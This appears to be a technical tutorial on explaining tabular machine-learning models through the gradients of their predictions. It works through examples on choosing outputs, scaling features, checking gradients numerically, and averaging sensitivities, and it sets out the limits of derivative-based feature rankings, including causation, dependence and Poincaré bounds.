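# Explaining a tabular model by the gradients of its predictions, and when to trust the explanation

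## What the derivative of a prediction tells you

A tabular model is a function f that takes one row of a table and returns a prediction. The row holds the values of d features, such as a patient's age, blood pressure and waist circumference. The prediction is a number, such as an expected price or the probability of death within five years. If f is smooth, its derivative with respect to a feature is the rate at which the prediction changes when that feature moves by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. This rate is the model's sensitivity to the feature at that row. Analysts average sensitivities over many rows to rank features, to find features that act jointly and to map which columns of a table predict one another. Calculating sensitivities takes little compute and, for a smooth model, is exact. Most mistakes happen when people interpret a fact about the model as a fact about the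 data or the world.

### The derivatives of a small model

Suppose a model predicts the cost of a repair in tens of dollars. The job lasts *a* hours, the mechanic earns *b* an hour, and the workshop costs 2 an hour to run, so *f*(*a*, *b*) = 2*a* + *ab*. For a one-hour job at a wage of 3, the model predicts 5, or fifty dollars.

The partial derivative of f with respect to a is the limit of [f(a + δ, b) − f(a, b)] / δ as δ approaches zero. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), a textbook, likens it to ordinary differentiation along one coordinate with the others held fixed. Here ∂f/∂a = 2 + b, which is 5 at this row, and ∂f/∂b = a, which is 1. The two derivatives have different units (cost per hour of work and cost per unit of wage), so you can't tell from their sizes alone which feature matters more.

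The gradient collects the partial derivatives into one vector, (5, 1), and gives a linear approximation of the model near the row. If the job is 0.1 hours longer and the wage is 0.1 higher, the approximation gives a rise of 5 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.6. The true rise is 0.61. The approximation gets worse further from the row because the gradient changes. For a two-hour job, the sensitivity to the wage is 2 instead of 1. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes gradients as a local stand-in for the coefficients of a linear model. In a linear model, the gradient equals the coefficients at every row.

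Some models have several outputs. Suppose this one also predicts the wages alone, g = ab, whose gradient at the same row is (3, 1). Stacking the two gradients gives the Jacobian, a matrix with one row per output and one column per feature:

| Output | Derivative in a | Derivative in b |
|---|---|---|
| f = 2a + ab | 5 | 1 |
| g = ab | 3 | 1 |

A classifier's Jacobian has a row for each class, so anyone who quotes a sensitivity has to say which output it belongs to.

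The Hessian holds the second derivatives of a single output, which are the rates at which the sensitivities change. For f, both ∂²f/∂a² and ∂²f/∂b² are zero because the cost is linear in each feature when the other is fixed. The mixed derivative ∂²f/∂a∂b is 1 because each unit of wage adds 1 to the cost of another hour. The missing 0.01 above is this mixed derivative times the two steps, 1 × 0.1 × 0.1.

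### One backward pass

For a neural network, the derivatives are computed by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to each operation in a program and gives exact results. The repair model's three operations are u = 2a, v = ab and f = u + v. A forward pass computes their values, 2, 3 and 5, and stores what the backward pass needs. The backward pass starts at the output, whose derivative with respect to itself is 1, and works back to the inputs. Since f is a sum, its derivatives with respect to u and v are both 1. Feature a affects the output through both u, which contributes 1 × 2 = 2, and v, which contributes 1 × b = 3, so the derivative with respect to a is 5. Feature b affects the output only through v, so the derivative with respect to b is 1 × a = 1. A single backward pass computes the whole gradient, and would do so even with a thousand features.

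Backpropagation, which trains neural networks, is the same procedure with derivatives taken with respect to the weights. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, point out that the same backward pass can also give the derivatives with respect to the inputs. A simple alternative is to change each feature slightly in turn and run the model again, but this takes at least one extra run per feature and introduces rounding error. On a formula from thermodynamics with 50 inputs, Baydin and colleagues got the gradient by a backward pass in about twice the time of one evaluation of the formula; changing each input in turn took about 29 times as long. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives the time of four to five evaluations as a common figure for the backward pass. The backward pass needs more memory, because the number of stored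 values grows with the number of operations. Hessians take more computation. The usual method, described in *Hessian-informed, Coordinate Friendly Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in Linear Time* (2026), differentiates the gradient once more for each feature, so the work grows with the number of features.

### Three questions that one number cannot settle

A derivative measures how the model's output responds to a feature. People commonly also want to use it to learn how the target (the real quantity that the model predicts) statistically depends on the feature, and what would happen if somebody changed the feature in the world. Both of these require assumptions that differentiation doesn't provide.

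A model's output can depend statistically on a feature that the model does not respond to. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) give an example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, and in the data x₂ always equals x₁. The derivative with respect to x₂ is zero everywhere because the model ignores x₂, yet anyone who knows x₂ can predict the output perfectly. The paper is about Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features by adding them one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the changes. The features not yet added still need values. If those values are typical given the features already known, x₂ gets half the credit in this example. If they come from the features' overall distribution, regardless of what is known, x₂ gets none. Janzing and colleagues regard only the second result as correct.

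Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither choice is right in general. They fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to a US health survey of 25,535 people, using age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not among the inputs, so the model's sensitivity to it is zero. The version of Shapley values that follows the correlations in the data still gave it credit, because it is correlated with features the model does use. That credit could be a mistake, or it could be useful, for example to someone checking whether a model relies on a forbidden attribute through correlated features.

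Chen and colleagues' experiment with genes is the better warning for users of gradients. They took gene-expression measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes out of 1,000, plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model with a penalty that drives many coefficients to exactly zero. A lasso tends to keep a few genes from a correlated group and drop the rest, and a dropped gene has a sensitivity of zero even if it is one of the 40. Shapley values that followed the correlations recovered more of the 40 genes than values that followed the model. Chen and colleagues also fitted an elastic net, whose penalty lets correlated features share the weight, and this model spread the weight over more of the correlated genes. The sensitivities changed between the two fits even though the data did not, because sensitivities are properties of the fitted model.

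Conversely, a suppressor variable has a non-zero sensitivity even though it is unrelated to the target, because the model uses it to cancel noise in another feature.

A sensitivity carries over to the data only if the model has learned the average target for each combination of features, and has its slopes right as well as its values. The derivative then compares the average target between rows that differ slightly in one feature and agree in all the others. This is still narrower than "the target depends on this feature", because it holds the other features fixed. Other methods do not need access to the model. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates feature importance from the data and the predictions alone. It builds on tabular foundation models, which are pretrained on many tables and take a new table's training rows as context. Without access to the model, such an estimate can only be true to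 the data, whereas a gradient starts from the model.

It is harder still to know what would happen in the world if a feature changed. Janzing and colleagues distinguish an object's true features from the numbers fed into the program. A derivative measures how changing an input number changes the output. It carries no information about causes outside the computer, where the target may even cause the feature. For example, if a model detects pneumonia from body temperature, its output will rise with temperature, and lowering a fever with paracetamol will lower the output without curing the pneumonia. *Position Paper* (Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that a predictive model alone cannot show whether a feature causes a change in the actual outcome, and that even perfect prediction does not settle the direction of causation. Establishing causation requires additional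 assumptions, such as a causal graph, which is a diagram of what influences what.

A partial derivative holds the other features fixed, but in practice they seldom stay fixed, so it can mislead even about how the prediction will change. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) criticises explanation methods for ignoring that a change in one input feature may cause a change in another. In the repair model, the sensitivity is +1 to the wage and +5 to the length of the job. Suppose that better-paid mechanics work faster, with each extra unit of wage shortening the job by a quarter of an hour. A small rise in the wage then changes the prediction at the rate 1 + 5 × (−0.25) = −0.25. The predicted cost falls, although the derivative of +1 was correct. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) shows a feature's direct effect beside its total effect, which includes the knock-on changes in other features, and finds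 that the two can differ in kind as well as in size.

This limits what we can conclude from another of Chen and colleagues' experiments, in which they modelled loan defaults on a lending site. They reset hypothetical applicants' highest-ranked features to the average, and the predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking followed the model than when it followed the correlations. That is good evidence about how to change the lender's score. The experiment did not test whether a real applicant could change those features one at a time, or would default less often afterwards.

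### Interaction is not dependence

Interaction between features is also sometimes confused with statistical dependence. Two features interact in a model if the effect of one on the prediction depends on the value of the other. For numeric features, *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008) defines x_j and x_k as interacting if the square of the mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂x_j∂x_k, averaged over the data, is greater than zero. (Averaging squared first derivatives in the same way gives the mean-square sensitivity.) If the features don't interact, f is a sum of two functions, one without x_j and the other without x_k. Two features are statistically dependent if they carry information about each other, regardless of how any model uses them.

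Interaction and dependence can each occur without the other. Let a and b be the results of two independent fair coin tosses, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and let the target be 1 when exactly one coin shows heads and 0 otherwise. The formula a + b − 2ab reproduces the target. Its mixed derivative is −2, so the coins interact strongly, and neither coin alone helps predict the target. In contrast, a model might predict a house's price by adding an amount per room to an amount per square metre. Bigger houses tend to have more rooms, so the two features are strongly dependent, but the mixed derivative is zero because the model adds a separate term for each feature.

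Scores of predictive power can fail to separate interaction between features from dependence between them. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, consider the target Y = X₁ + X₂ + cX₁X₂, where c sets the interaction and both features are normally distributed with variance 1 and covariance β, which sets the dependence. There is neither interaction nor dependence when c = β = 0, and there are both when c = √6 and β = 0.5. In each case either feature alone explains half the variance of Y and the pair explains all of it, because in the second case the gain from the interaction exactly offsets the redundancy. No score built from those percentages can distinguish the two cases. The mixed derivative can, since it equals c, which is zero in the first case and about 2.45 in the second. It does not depend on β, so detecting the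 dependence requires looking at the feature columns themselves.

König and colleagues use a stricter notion of interaction that depends on β. They fit the best additive model and count only the remainder as interaction. When the features are correlated, a curve in X₁ plus a curve in X₂ can reproduce part of the product X₁X₂. At β = 0.5 the product has a variance of 1.25, and additive terms account for 0.8 of that 1.25. So "interaction" can mean a property of the formula alone or of the formula together with the data, and the two can differ in size.

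Dependence between features can also cause a model to learn interactions that the target does not have. If the target is x₁² and x₂ is nearly a copy of x₁, a model that has learned x₁x₂ will predict about as well as one that has learned x₁², but its mixed derivative is 1 and the target's is 0. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* calls these interactions spurious and notes that even a highly accurate model can contain them.

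### Where the method comes from

Engineers and environmental scientists were doing this long before machine learning researchers did. Sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's inputs influence its output, developed in the 1970s and 1980s, when computer simulations became common and people needed to know which of their many inputs mattered. In 1990 Ilya Sobol' proposed splitting the variance of the output into shares due to each input alone and to inputs in combination, now called Sobol' indices. A year later Max Morris published the method of elementary effects, which screens inputs with less computation. It follows random paths through the input space, changing one input at a time by a set step and recording the change in output per unit of step. An input is influential if the average of these changes is large, and its effect is curved or depends on other inputs if they vary widely.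 Later methods instead averaged derivatives at randomly sampled points, which is almost what analysts now do with the rows of a table.

Machine learning arrived at the same idea through image classification. In 2014 Simonyan and colleagues explained an image classifier by approximating it linearly around one image and shading each pixel by the size of its derivative, which produced a saliency map. Scholbeck and colleagues argue that all of interpretable machine learning is a form of sensitivity analysis, and that its practitioners have reinvented much of the older field because they hadn't read its literature. The argument is persuasive for gradients, with one difference that they note. The builder of a physical simulator can legitimately run it at any combination of inputs, whereas a model trained on a table is fitted only to the combinations that occur there. Since the columns usually depend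 on one another, large regions of the input space contain no training data. Scholbeck and colleagues therefore suggest computing derivatives only where the training data are dense.

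## Computing the sensitivities and averaging them over rows

To rank a fitted model's features, an analyst has to choose an output to differentiate, put the features on a common scale, run the backward passes and average the results over rows. Each of these choices can change the ranking, even when the model and table stay the same.

### Which output to differentiate

A neural network that classifies rows usually computes a score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits f₁, …, f_C into probabilities, p_i = exp(f_i) / Σ_j exp(f_j). In training, a loss measures how badly the probabilities fit the correct class. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. Logits, probabilities and losses are all functions of the inputs, and software can differentiate any of them. Much of the published work on images differentiates the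 logit of a single class.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) showed in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* why a single logit is a bad choice of output to differentiate. Adding any function g(x) to every logit multiplies every term in the softmax formula by exp(g(x)), which cancels. The probabilities and the loss stay the same at every row, but the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of g.

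Consider two models of a two-class problem with features a and b. One has the logits 2a and 0, and the other has the logits 2a + 5b and 5b. Both give the first class a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−2a)), so they make identical predictions for every row. At a = 0 their derivatives with respect to (a, b) are:

| Output | Logits 2a and 0 | Logits 2a + 5b and 5b |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of the first class | (2, 0) | (2, 5) |
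| First logit minus second logit | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Probability of the first class | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |

The second model's first logit depends more on b than on a, but b has no effect on any of the model's predictions. Cross-entropy doesn't prevent this, because it depends only on the probabilities.

The logit gradients of ordinary image classifiers tend to pick out sensible regions of a picture, and Srinivas and Fleuret asked why. They hypothesised that each logit behaves like the logarithm of a density, up to a constant, so its gradient points towards more typical examples of the class. To test this, they trained a classifier of small photographs with a penalty that brought this implied density closer to the real one. The gradients became more structured and more useful as explanations, although accuracy fell by about six percentage points. Reducing the match had the opposite effect.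 If the same holds for tables, the gradient of a raw logit partly reflects which rows are common rather than how the model tells the classes apart.

Probabilities and differences between logits both avoid the problem. The difference f_i − f_j equals log(p_i / p_j), the log odds of one class against another. A two-class model with only one logit doesn't have the problem, because that logit is already the log odds. Probabilities are easier to explain, but they flatten near 0 and 1. In the example, the derivative of the probability with respect to a is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 at a = 0 and only 0.005 at a = 3, where p is 0.998. The derivative of the log odds is 2 at both rows. An average of probability derivatives therefore gives most weight to the rows on which the model is undecided. This is useful for finding what could tip a borderline decision, but log odds are better for describing the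 model's formula across all rows.

The loss is also unaffected by a shared shift, but its derivative measures the change in the model's error rather than in its prediction, and computing it requires the correct label. In the example, the derivative equals 2(p − y), where y is 1 for rows of the first class and 0 for the others. It is close to zero on rows that the model gets confidently right. If p is the true probability of the first class at every row, p − y averages to zero, so the loss derivative does too, however heavily the model relies on a. Srinivas and Fleuret add that two models can have nearly equal losses and very different loss gradients.

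### Putting features on one scale

Suppose a model's predicted score rises by 0.00002 per dollar of income and by 0.01 per year of age. The derivative for age is 500 times larger because a year is a big unit and a dollar is a small one. A common remedy is to multiply each derivative by the feature's standard deviation. If the standard deviations are 30,000 dollars for income and 12 years for age, the scaled sensitivities are 0.6 for income and 0.12 for age, which makes income's five times larger.

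The chain rule justifies multiplying the gradient by the standard deviation. If a feature is written as x = m + sz, where m is its mean, s its standard deviation and z the number of standard deviations from the mean, then ∂f/∂z = s × ∂f/∂x. Many pipelines standardise the columns this way before the model receives them. The gradient with respect to the model's inputs is then already per standard deviation, and multiplying it by s would wrongly scale it twice.

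A few very high incomes can double the standard deviation of income, which doubles the apparent importance of income for every other row. The distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles is less sensitive to such rows and can be used instead. The ranking can also depend on whether the analyst measures changes in income in dollars or in percentages, and both are reasonable. The derivative with respect to the logarithm of income is income times the ordinary derivative. If the ordinary derivative is 0.00002 per dollar, the logarithmic one is 1 at an income of 50,000 dollars, so a 1% rise in income adds about 0.01 to the score. At 200,000 dollars, the same ordinary derivative gives 4. None of these figures predicts the effect of changing a column by a full standard deviation unless the model is close to linear over that distance.

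Some methods multiply the derivative by the feature's value instead of its spread. *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules* (Lotfian Delouee, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the absolute derivative by the absolute value of the feature to find which measurements drive a clinical model's internal variables. The numeric inputs are standardised, so a patient with exactly average glucose gets a glucose score of zero, however steeply the model responds to glucose. In a linear model, this product is the size of the contribution made by the patient's difference from the average. It is useful for explaining one patient's result, but it does not measure sensitivity.

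### Columns and models without a useful derivative

Blood group cannot change by a small amount, because it has no values that lie close together. If a pipeline codes the groups A, B, AB and O as 1 to 4 and passes the numbers to a network, automatic differentiation will still return a derivative for the column. For a row with group A, this derivative is the response to moving slightly towards B, and it would be different if the groups were listed in another order. This problem can arise with tabular foundation models. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) says that version 2 of TabPFN, the best-known model of this kind, starts its preprocessing by encoding categorical features as numbers and normalising all features.

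Other networks look up a learned vector for each category, so the output has no derivative with respect to the category. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues use such a network. To cover the categorical columns, they use attention weights, which are the proportions in which the network draws on each feature's vector when it summarises the patient. They normalise the gradient scores and the attention weights separately and average the two. The result covers every column, but an attention weight does not measure a change in the output, and they report that studies of attention as an explanation have reached mixed conclusions.

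Switching the category and running the model again is more direct. For a smoking column, the analyst sets each row to "smoker" and then to "non-smoker", leaves the other features alone, and averages the difference between the two predictions over the rows. This average is in the units of the output, so it can be listed with derivatives that have been multiplied by a standard deviation. With more than two categories, the analyst can report each category's difference from a reference category.

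Tree ensembles, such as random forests and gradient-boosted trees, have a worse problem, one that affects every column. Their predictions are step functions. If a tree predicts a risk of 0.2 below age 50 and 0.7 from 50 upwards, the derivative is zero at every age except 50, where it does not exist. The average over any real table is zero, although the predicted risk rises by 0.5 at age 50. An analyst can use finite-step responses or Shapley values instead. Another option is to fit a smooth model to the ensemble's predictions and differentiate that, but the sensitivities then describe the smooth model. They apply to the trees only to the extent that the two models' predictions rise and fall together.

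Hard preprocessing steps such as rounding, binning and thresholding can block the gradient even when the model behind them is smooth, because their outputs stay constant under a tiny change in the input. Pandya, Bryan and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Introducing sapphire* when comparing their differentiable model of galaxy formation with observations. They needed the average properties of galaxies at different masses. The usual method sorts galaxies into fixed mass bins, which blocks the gradient. They used soft bins instead, in which every galaxy counts towards every average, with a weight that falls smoothly as its mass gets further from the bin's centre.

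Soft age bands would work the same way for a table if the analyst retrains the model on them. Inserting them in front of a model trained on hard bands changes its predictions. Alternatively, the analyst can differentiate with respect to the processed column and report the result as a sensitivity to the age band.

### Query rows and context rows

A tabular foundation model takes context rows, whose labels are known, and query rows, whose labels it predicts. The prediction f(x*, D) is differentiable with respect to both the query row x* and the whole context D. *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN* (Rundel, Kobialka and colleagues, 2024) implements both derivatives and uses them for different purposes.

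A toy model with one feature makes the difference visible. The context has two rows, one at x = 0 with label 0 and one at x = 1 with label 1. For a query at q, the model averages the two labels, with weights proportional to exp(−2 × squared distance from q). At q = 0.5 the weights are equal and the prediction is 0.5. Its derivatives are:

| What moves | Derivative of the prediction |
|---|---|
| The query's feature | +1 |
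| The feature of the context row with label 0 | −0.5 |
| The feature of the context row with label 1 | −0.5 |
| The label of the context row with label 1 | +0.5 |

The derivative for the query row is the sensitivity defined in the previous section. It describes how the prediction changes if one patient's reading changes while the training table stays the same. The three feature derivatives add up to zero, so if a laboratory recalibrated its instrument and every reading, old and new, went up by the same small amount, the prediction would not change. An analyst who differentiates with respect to the training rows, or moves the query and training rows together, gets a valid derivative but not the sensitivity.

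Rundel and colleagues use the derivatives for context rows to value data. For each training row, they compute the gradient of the model's loss on the query rows with respect to that row's features and label, then take the gradient's length. A large length means that a small change to the training row would change the loss a lot. The length does not rank the features. *TICDA* (2026) calls this kind of work tabular in-context data attribution.

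In the TabPFN that Rundel and colleagues studied, query rows draw information from context rows but not from each other. The analyst can therefore add up the predictions for many query rows and run one backward pass. The gradient of the sum with respect to one row's features is the gradient of that row's own prediction, because the other predictions don't depend on those features.

Research into the inner workings of TabPFN suggests that the toy model is a fair caricature. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found that in version 2 a weighted vote over the context labels, with weights read from one late layer, tracked the predicted probabilities with a mean correlation of 0.89. The weights were very uneven, and the largest averaged 0.925. When the researchers made them uniform, accuracy dropped from 0.87 to 0.49, the score for always guessing the commonest class. (Version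 2 is no longer the latest. *TICDA* cites a 2026 technical report on TabPFN-3.5, and the details may have changed.)

With weights this concentrated, computing sensitivities at the training rows seems risky. A query that is also in the context can match its own copy, which carries the correct label, and the derivative may mostly reflect how quickly that match weakens as the query moves away. Computing sensitivities at rows outside the context avoids this problem.

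These models can also be explained without gradients, with little extra compute. shapiq's *Explaining TabPFN*, a guide to a software library, recommends removing a column from both the context and the query rows and predicting again. Most models would need retraining, but these need only one more forward pass. Rundel and colleagues use the same method to measure how much the error grows without each column. It also works for categorical columns. The result reflects the data more than it reflects one fixed function. The model can make up for a missing column with others that are correlated with it, so even a column with a large sensitivity can be dispensable.

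### Checking the code

Automatic differentiation is exact, but the program around it can still be wrong. An analyst may have differentiated the wrong output, mixed up two columns, forgotten that the pipeline standardises its inputs, or left on dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Comparing the gradient with a numerical estimate from a very small change in the input catches most of these errors.

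The gradient is usually checked against the central difference, [f(x + hv) − f(x − hv)] / 2h, where h is a small number and v is a direction of length 1. This should equal the dot product of v with the gradient. For the repair model of the previous section, f = 2a + ab, the gradient at (1, 3) is (5, 1), so the slope in the direction (0.6, 0.8) should be 5 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 3.8. With h = 0.1, the model gives 5.3848 on one side and 4.6248 on the other, and their difference divided by 0.2 is 3.8. One random direction tests all the features together, and if the test fails, moving one feature at a time shows which derivatives are wrong.

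The step can be too large or too small. For x³ at x = 1, where the derivative is 3, the central difference with step h is 3 + h². A step of 0.1 gives 3.01 and a step of 0.01 gives 3.0001. With a much smaller step, rounding error dominates, because the computer subtracts two nearly equal numbers. Networks usually run in single precision, which stores a number near 5 to within about 0.0000002. In the repair example, a step of one millionth would make the difference between the two predictions only 0.0000076, so rounding could make the slope wrong by 6%. PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, has a gradient check with a default step of one millionth. According to its documentation, the check will probably fail in anything less than double precision, which keeps about 16 digits.

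Reports from scientific computing show both effects. *A High-Precision, Differentiable Code for Solar System Ephemerides* (2025) compared its gradients with numerical ones at smaller and smaller steps. The two converged at first, but some numerical derivatives got worse again at the smallest steps. *Torch-DPhys* (2026), a framework for physics simulation, reached agreement to about one part in a million at a step of 0.001, but rounding had begun to limit further gains at 0.0001. *Archimedean Copula Inference via Taylor-Mode AD* (2026) reached agreement to better than one part in a hundred million. A neural network in double precision should come close to these figures, so a disagreement of 1% means something is wrong.

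A comparison can fail even when the code has no bug. *CLM-JAX v3.2.46* (2026), a differentiable model of the land surface, made 122,216 such comparisons. In 34,741 of them (28%), the numerical derivative never settled as the step size changed, because a small step in some directions switched the model from one branch of its code to another. The derivative settled in 89% of cases where the ground was free of snow and frost, but in only 62% where it was not. Trying several step sizes helps because a numerical derivative that won't settle is a sign of a jump or a kink in the model near that row.

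The check can also pass when the gradient is useless. If a pipeline rounds age to the nearest ten years, automatic differentiation and a finite difference with a tiny step both give zero, even though age may be the most important feature in the table.

### Mean, mean absolute value, mean square and spread

Each row now has one sensitivity per feature, and we can summarise a feature's sensitivities over the rows in several ways. Suppose f = x² and x has a standard normal distribution. The derivative is 2x, which is negative for half the rows and positive for the other half. Its signed mean is 0, its mean absolute value is 2√(2/π), or about 1.6, and its mean square is 4. Someone who looked only at the signed mean would wrongly conclude that the model ignores x.

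The table compares this model with f = 2x and with a model that responds very steeply to x, but in only one row out of a hundred.

| Model | Signed mean | Mean absolute value | Mean square | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = x² | 0 | 1.6 | 4 | 2 |
| f = 2x | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Slope of 20 in 1% of rows, otherwise 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4 | 2.0 |

All three have the same mean square. It equals the square of the signed mean plus the square of the standard deviation, so a steady slope, one that changes sign, and one that is zero on most rows can all give the same value. The signed mean is the right summary of an effect's direction, and it should always be reported with the standard deviation. For ranking features, the mean absolute value is a safer default than the mean square because a few steep rows dominate it less. Later authors made a similar change to Morris's screening method,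 replacing its signed mean with the mean absolute value for rankings because effects of opposite sign cancel.

The mean square has the units of the squared derivative, so analysts often report its square root. The mean squares form the diagonal of the gradient outer-product matrix, which is useful for studying interactions. They are attractive mainly because a theorem connects them to the variance of the output.

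### From the mean square to variance explained

The total Sobol' index of a feature is the share of the output's variance that involves the feature, either alone or in combination with others. If the features are independent, it has a simple form. Fix all the other features at the values of a random row, let only x_i vary, and measure the variance of f. Average this over rows and divide by the total variance:

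S_i = E[Var(f | the other features)] / Var(f)

Estimating S_i directly takes many runs of the model. *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures* (Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues, 2012) and *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (Roustant, Barthe and Iooss, 2018) show how the mean-square sensitivity gives an upper limit on S_i.

The argument rests on the Poincaré inequality. For many distributions of a single variable x_i there is a constant C_i such that every smooth function g of that variable satisfies

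Var(g) ≤ C_i × E[g′(x_i)²].

In words, a function with small slopes cannot vary much. With the other features fixed, f is a function of x_i alone and its slope is ∂f/∂x_i, so the inequality applies to it. Averaging both sides over the other features turns the left side into the numerator of S_i and the right side into C_i times the mean-square sensitivity. Dividing by the output's variance gives

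S_i ≤ C_i × E[(∂f/∂x_i)²] / Var(f).

For a normally distributed feature, the smallest possible C_i is the variance, so the numerator of the bound is the mean square of the sensitivity per standard deviation. For a uniform distribution on an interval of width w, the smallest possible C_i is w²/π².

If f = a + b, with a and b independent and standard normal, both derivatives are 1 everywhere, both constants are 1, and the variance of f is 2. The bound for each feature is 1 × 1 / 2 = 1/2, which is exactly its share of the variance. If a and b are uniform instead, the true share is still 1/2 but the bound is 0.61. For f = x², with x standard normal, the mean square of the derivative is 4 and the variance of f is 2, so the bound is 2. The true share is 1, and no share can exceed 1, so this bound is correct but gives no information.

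Lamboni and colleagues tried the bound on a standard test function with 20 independent inputs, of which only ten have any real influence. They gave the inputs a mixture of distributions. These are some of their results:

| Input | Total Sobol' index | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.173 | 0.209 |
| X2 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| X3 | 0.165 | 7.981 |
| X5 | 0.055 | 1.526 |
| X9 | 0.192 | 0.230 |
| X11 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
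| X14 | 0.003 | 0.014 |

The bound works well for discarding inputs but badly for ranking them. X11 and X14 cannot account for more than 1.4% of the variance, whatever their exact indices are. However, X5 has the second-largest bound and only the ninth-largest index. A large bound can mean that the input matters, or only that the inequality is loose for the input's distribution and the shape of f.

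The savings in computation depend on the backward pass. Lamboni and colleagues computed 10,000 gradients by changing each input in turn, which took 210,000 runs of the function. Estimating all the Sobol' indices once took 220,000 runs, so the gradients saved almost no computation. With a neural network, the same gradients would take 10,000 backward passes, each requiring about as much computation as a few runs.

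Tables often fail to meet the theorem's conditions. For example, f must be smooth enough for its slopes to account for its changes. A tree ensemble has a mean-square sensitivity of zero, which would make the bound zero for every feature. Gaps in the data can also make the theorem fail. Roustant and colleagues give the example of a variable that is uniform on the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3. A smooth function can be 0 on the lower interval and 1 on the upper one, rising only in the gap. Its derivative is then zero at every row, yet the feature explains all of the variance, so no constant C_i exists for such a distribution.

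There is also no such bound for distributions with heavy tails, which are common in columns of money. Heredia, Joulin and Roustant (2024), in *On One Dimensional Weighted Poincaré Inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis*, address this by multiplying the squared derivative by a weight that depends on the feature's value before averaging. Well-chosen weights also tighten the bound where the ordinary one is valid but loose, as they found on a model of river flooding.

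Roustant and colleagues show that replacing each value with its quantile (its rank as a fraction between 0 and 1) to remove heavy tails can make a mean-square ranking less reliable. In the example f = a + b with normal features, the true shares remain one half after the change, but the derivative with respect to the quantile grows without limit in the tails, so its mean square becomes infinite. A mean-square ranking on quantile-transformed columns can therefore depend mostly on a few extreme rows.

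The independence of the features is the hardest condition to meet. The derivation assumes that x_i keeps the same distribution when the other features are fixed, and splitting the variance into shares also requires independence. Suppose that a table contains ten identical copies of a standard normal column and the model adds them up. The variance of the output is 100, every derivative is 1, and the formula limits each column to 1% of the variance, yet any one of the columns predicts the output perfectly. *On Weighted Poincaré Inequalities for Multivariate Liouville Distributions* (Heredia, 2026) relaxes the condition to allow dependence within groups of features but not between them, and the bound then applies to each group as a whole. Most columns in an ordinary table are at least weakly related, so the calculation is better treated as a rough screen than as a guarantee.

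### Sampling error and differences between subgroups

An average over a sample of rows has a sampling error. For the signed mean, the standard error is the standard deviation of the sensitivities divided by the square root of the number of rows. In the example f = x², a sample of 100 rows gives a standard error of 0.2. For the other averages, the bootstrap is easier. The analyst draws 100 rows from the sample at random with replacement, recomputes the average, repeats this a thousand times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. This needs no new backward passes, because the sensitivities of the individual rows have already been computed. If several rows come from one patient, the analyst should resample patients instead of rows.

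Some averages take more data to estimate precisely than others. For f = x² with 100 rows, the standard error is about 8% of the value for the mean absolute sensitivity and 14% for the mean square. Sampling error is a bigger problem when steep rows are rare. If the model responds to a feature in only 1% of rows, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. Every average is then zero, and the bootstrap interval has zero width because the bootstrap only redraws rows from the sample.

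The bootstrap over rows also treats the model as fixed, so it leaves out the variation between models fitted to slightly different data. That variation can be much larger when columns are correlated, as it was when a lasso and an elastic net spread their weight over different genes. Measuring it requires refitting the model on resampled tables, or at least from several random starting points. With a tabular foundation model, resampling the context rows is enough.

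A precise average can still be a poor summary if groups of rows differ. If the slope is +1 for women and −1 for men, the signed mean over a balanced table is zero, however many rows it has. The mean absolute value is 1, which is the correct magnitude for both groups but doesn't show that the signs differ. Plotting the sensitivities against the feature itself and against a few others usually reveals such patterns.

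Pandya and colleagues computed a million Jacobians of their galaxy model, for 1,000 simulated clumps of dark matter at each of 1,000 parameter settings, and split the results by mass. One parameter dominated almost everywhere: the one that controls what fraction of the energy from exploding stars goes into the winds that blow gas out of a galaxy. Its influence dropped at low masses and high settings because the code caps this fraction at 1, and raising the parameter beyond that point has no effect. An average over all masses would have mixed this weak response with the strong response elsewhere.

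The split by mass also revealed a band in which four other parameters seemed to have no effect. These are exponents in formulas of the form (V/125)^α, where V is a velocity that increases with mass. The band appears only because the modellers chose 125 as the reference velocity. At V = 125 the formula equals 1 for any α, so its derivative with respect to α is zero.

The mean Jacobian is a fair summary when the Jacobian varies little between samples. *Learning Minimal Representations of Fermionic Ground States* (Frohnert, Koridon and Polla, 2025) describes a network trained to compress a description of interacting electrons on a chain of sites. For six sites, its encoder turns 18 measured quantities into five numbers. Over 10,000 samples, the standard deviations of the entries in the encoder's Jacobian add up to about 16% of the sum of the absolute values of their means. (For f = x², the same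 ratio would be infinite because the mean derivative is zero.) The encoder therefore applies almost the same linear map to every sample, and the mean Jacobian can be read much like a table of coefficients. A small entry could still vary a good deal relative to its own mean, because the 16% is a total over all the entries.

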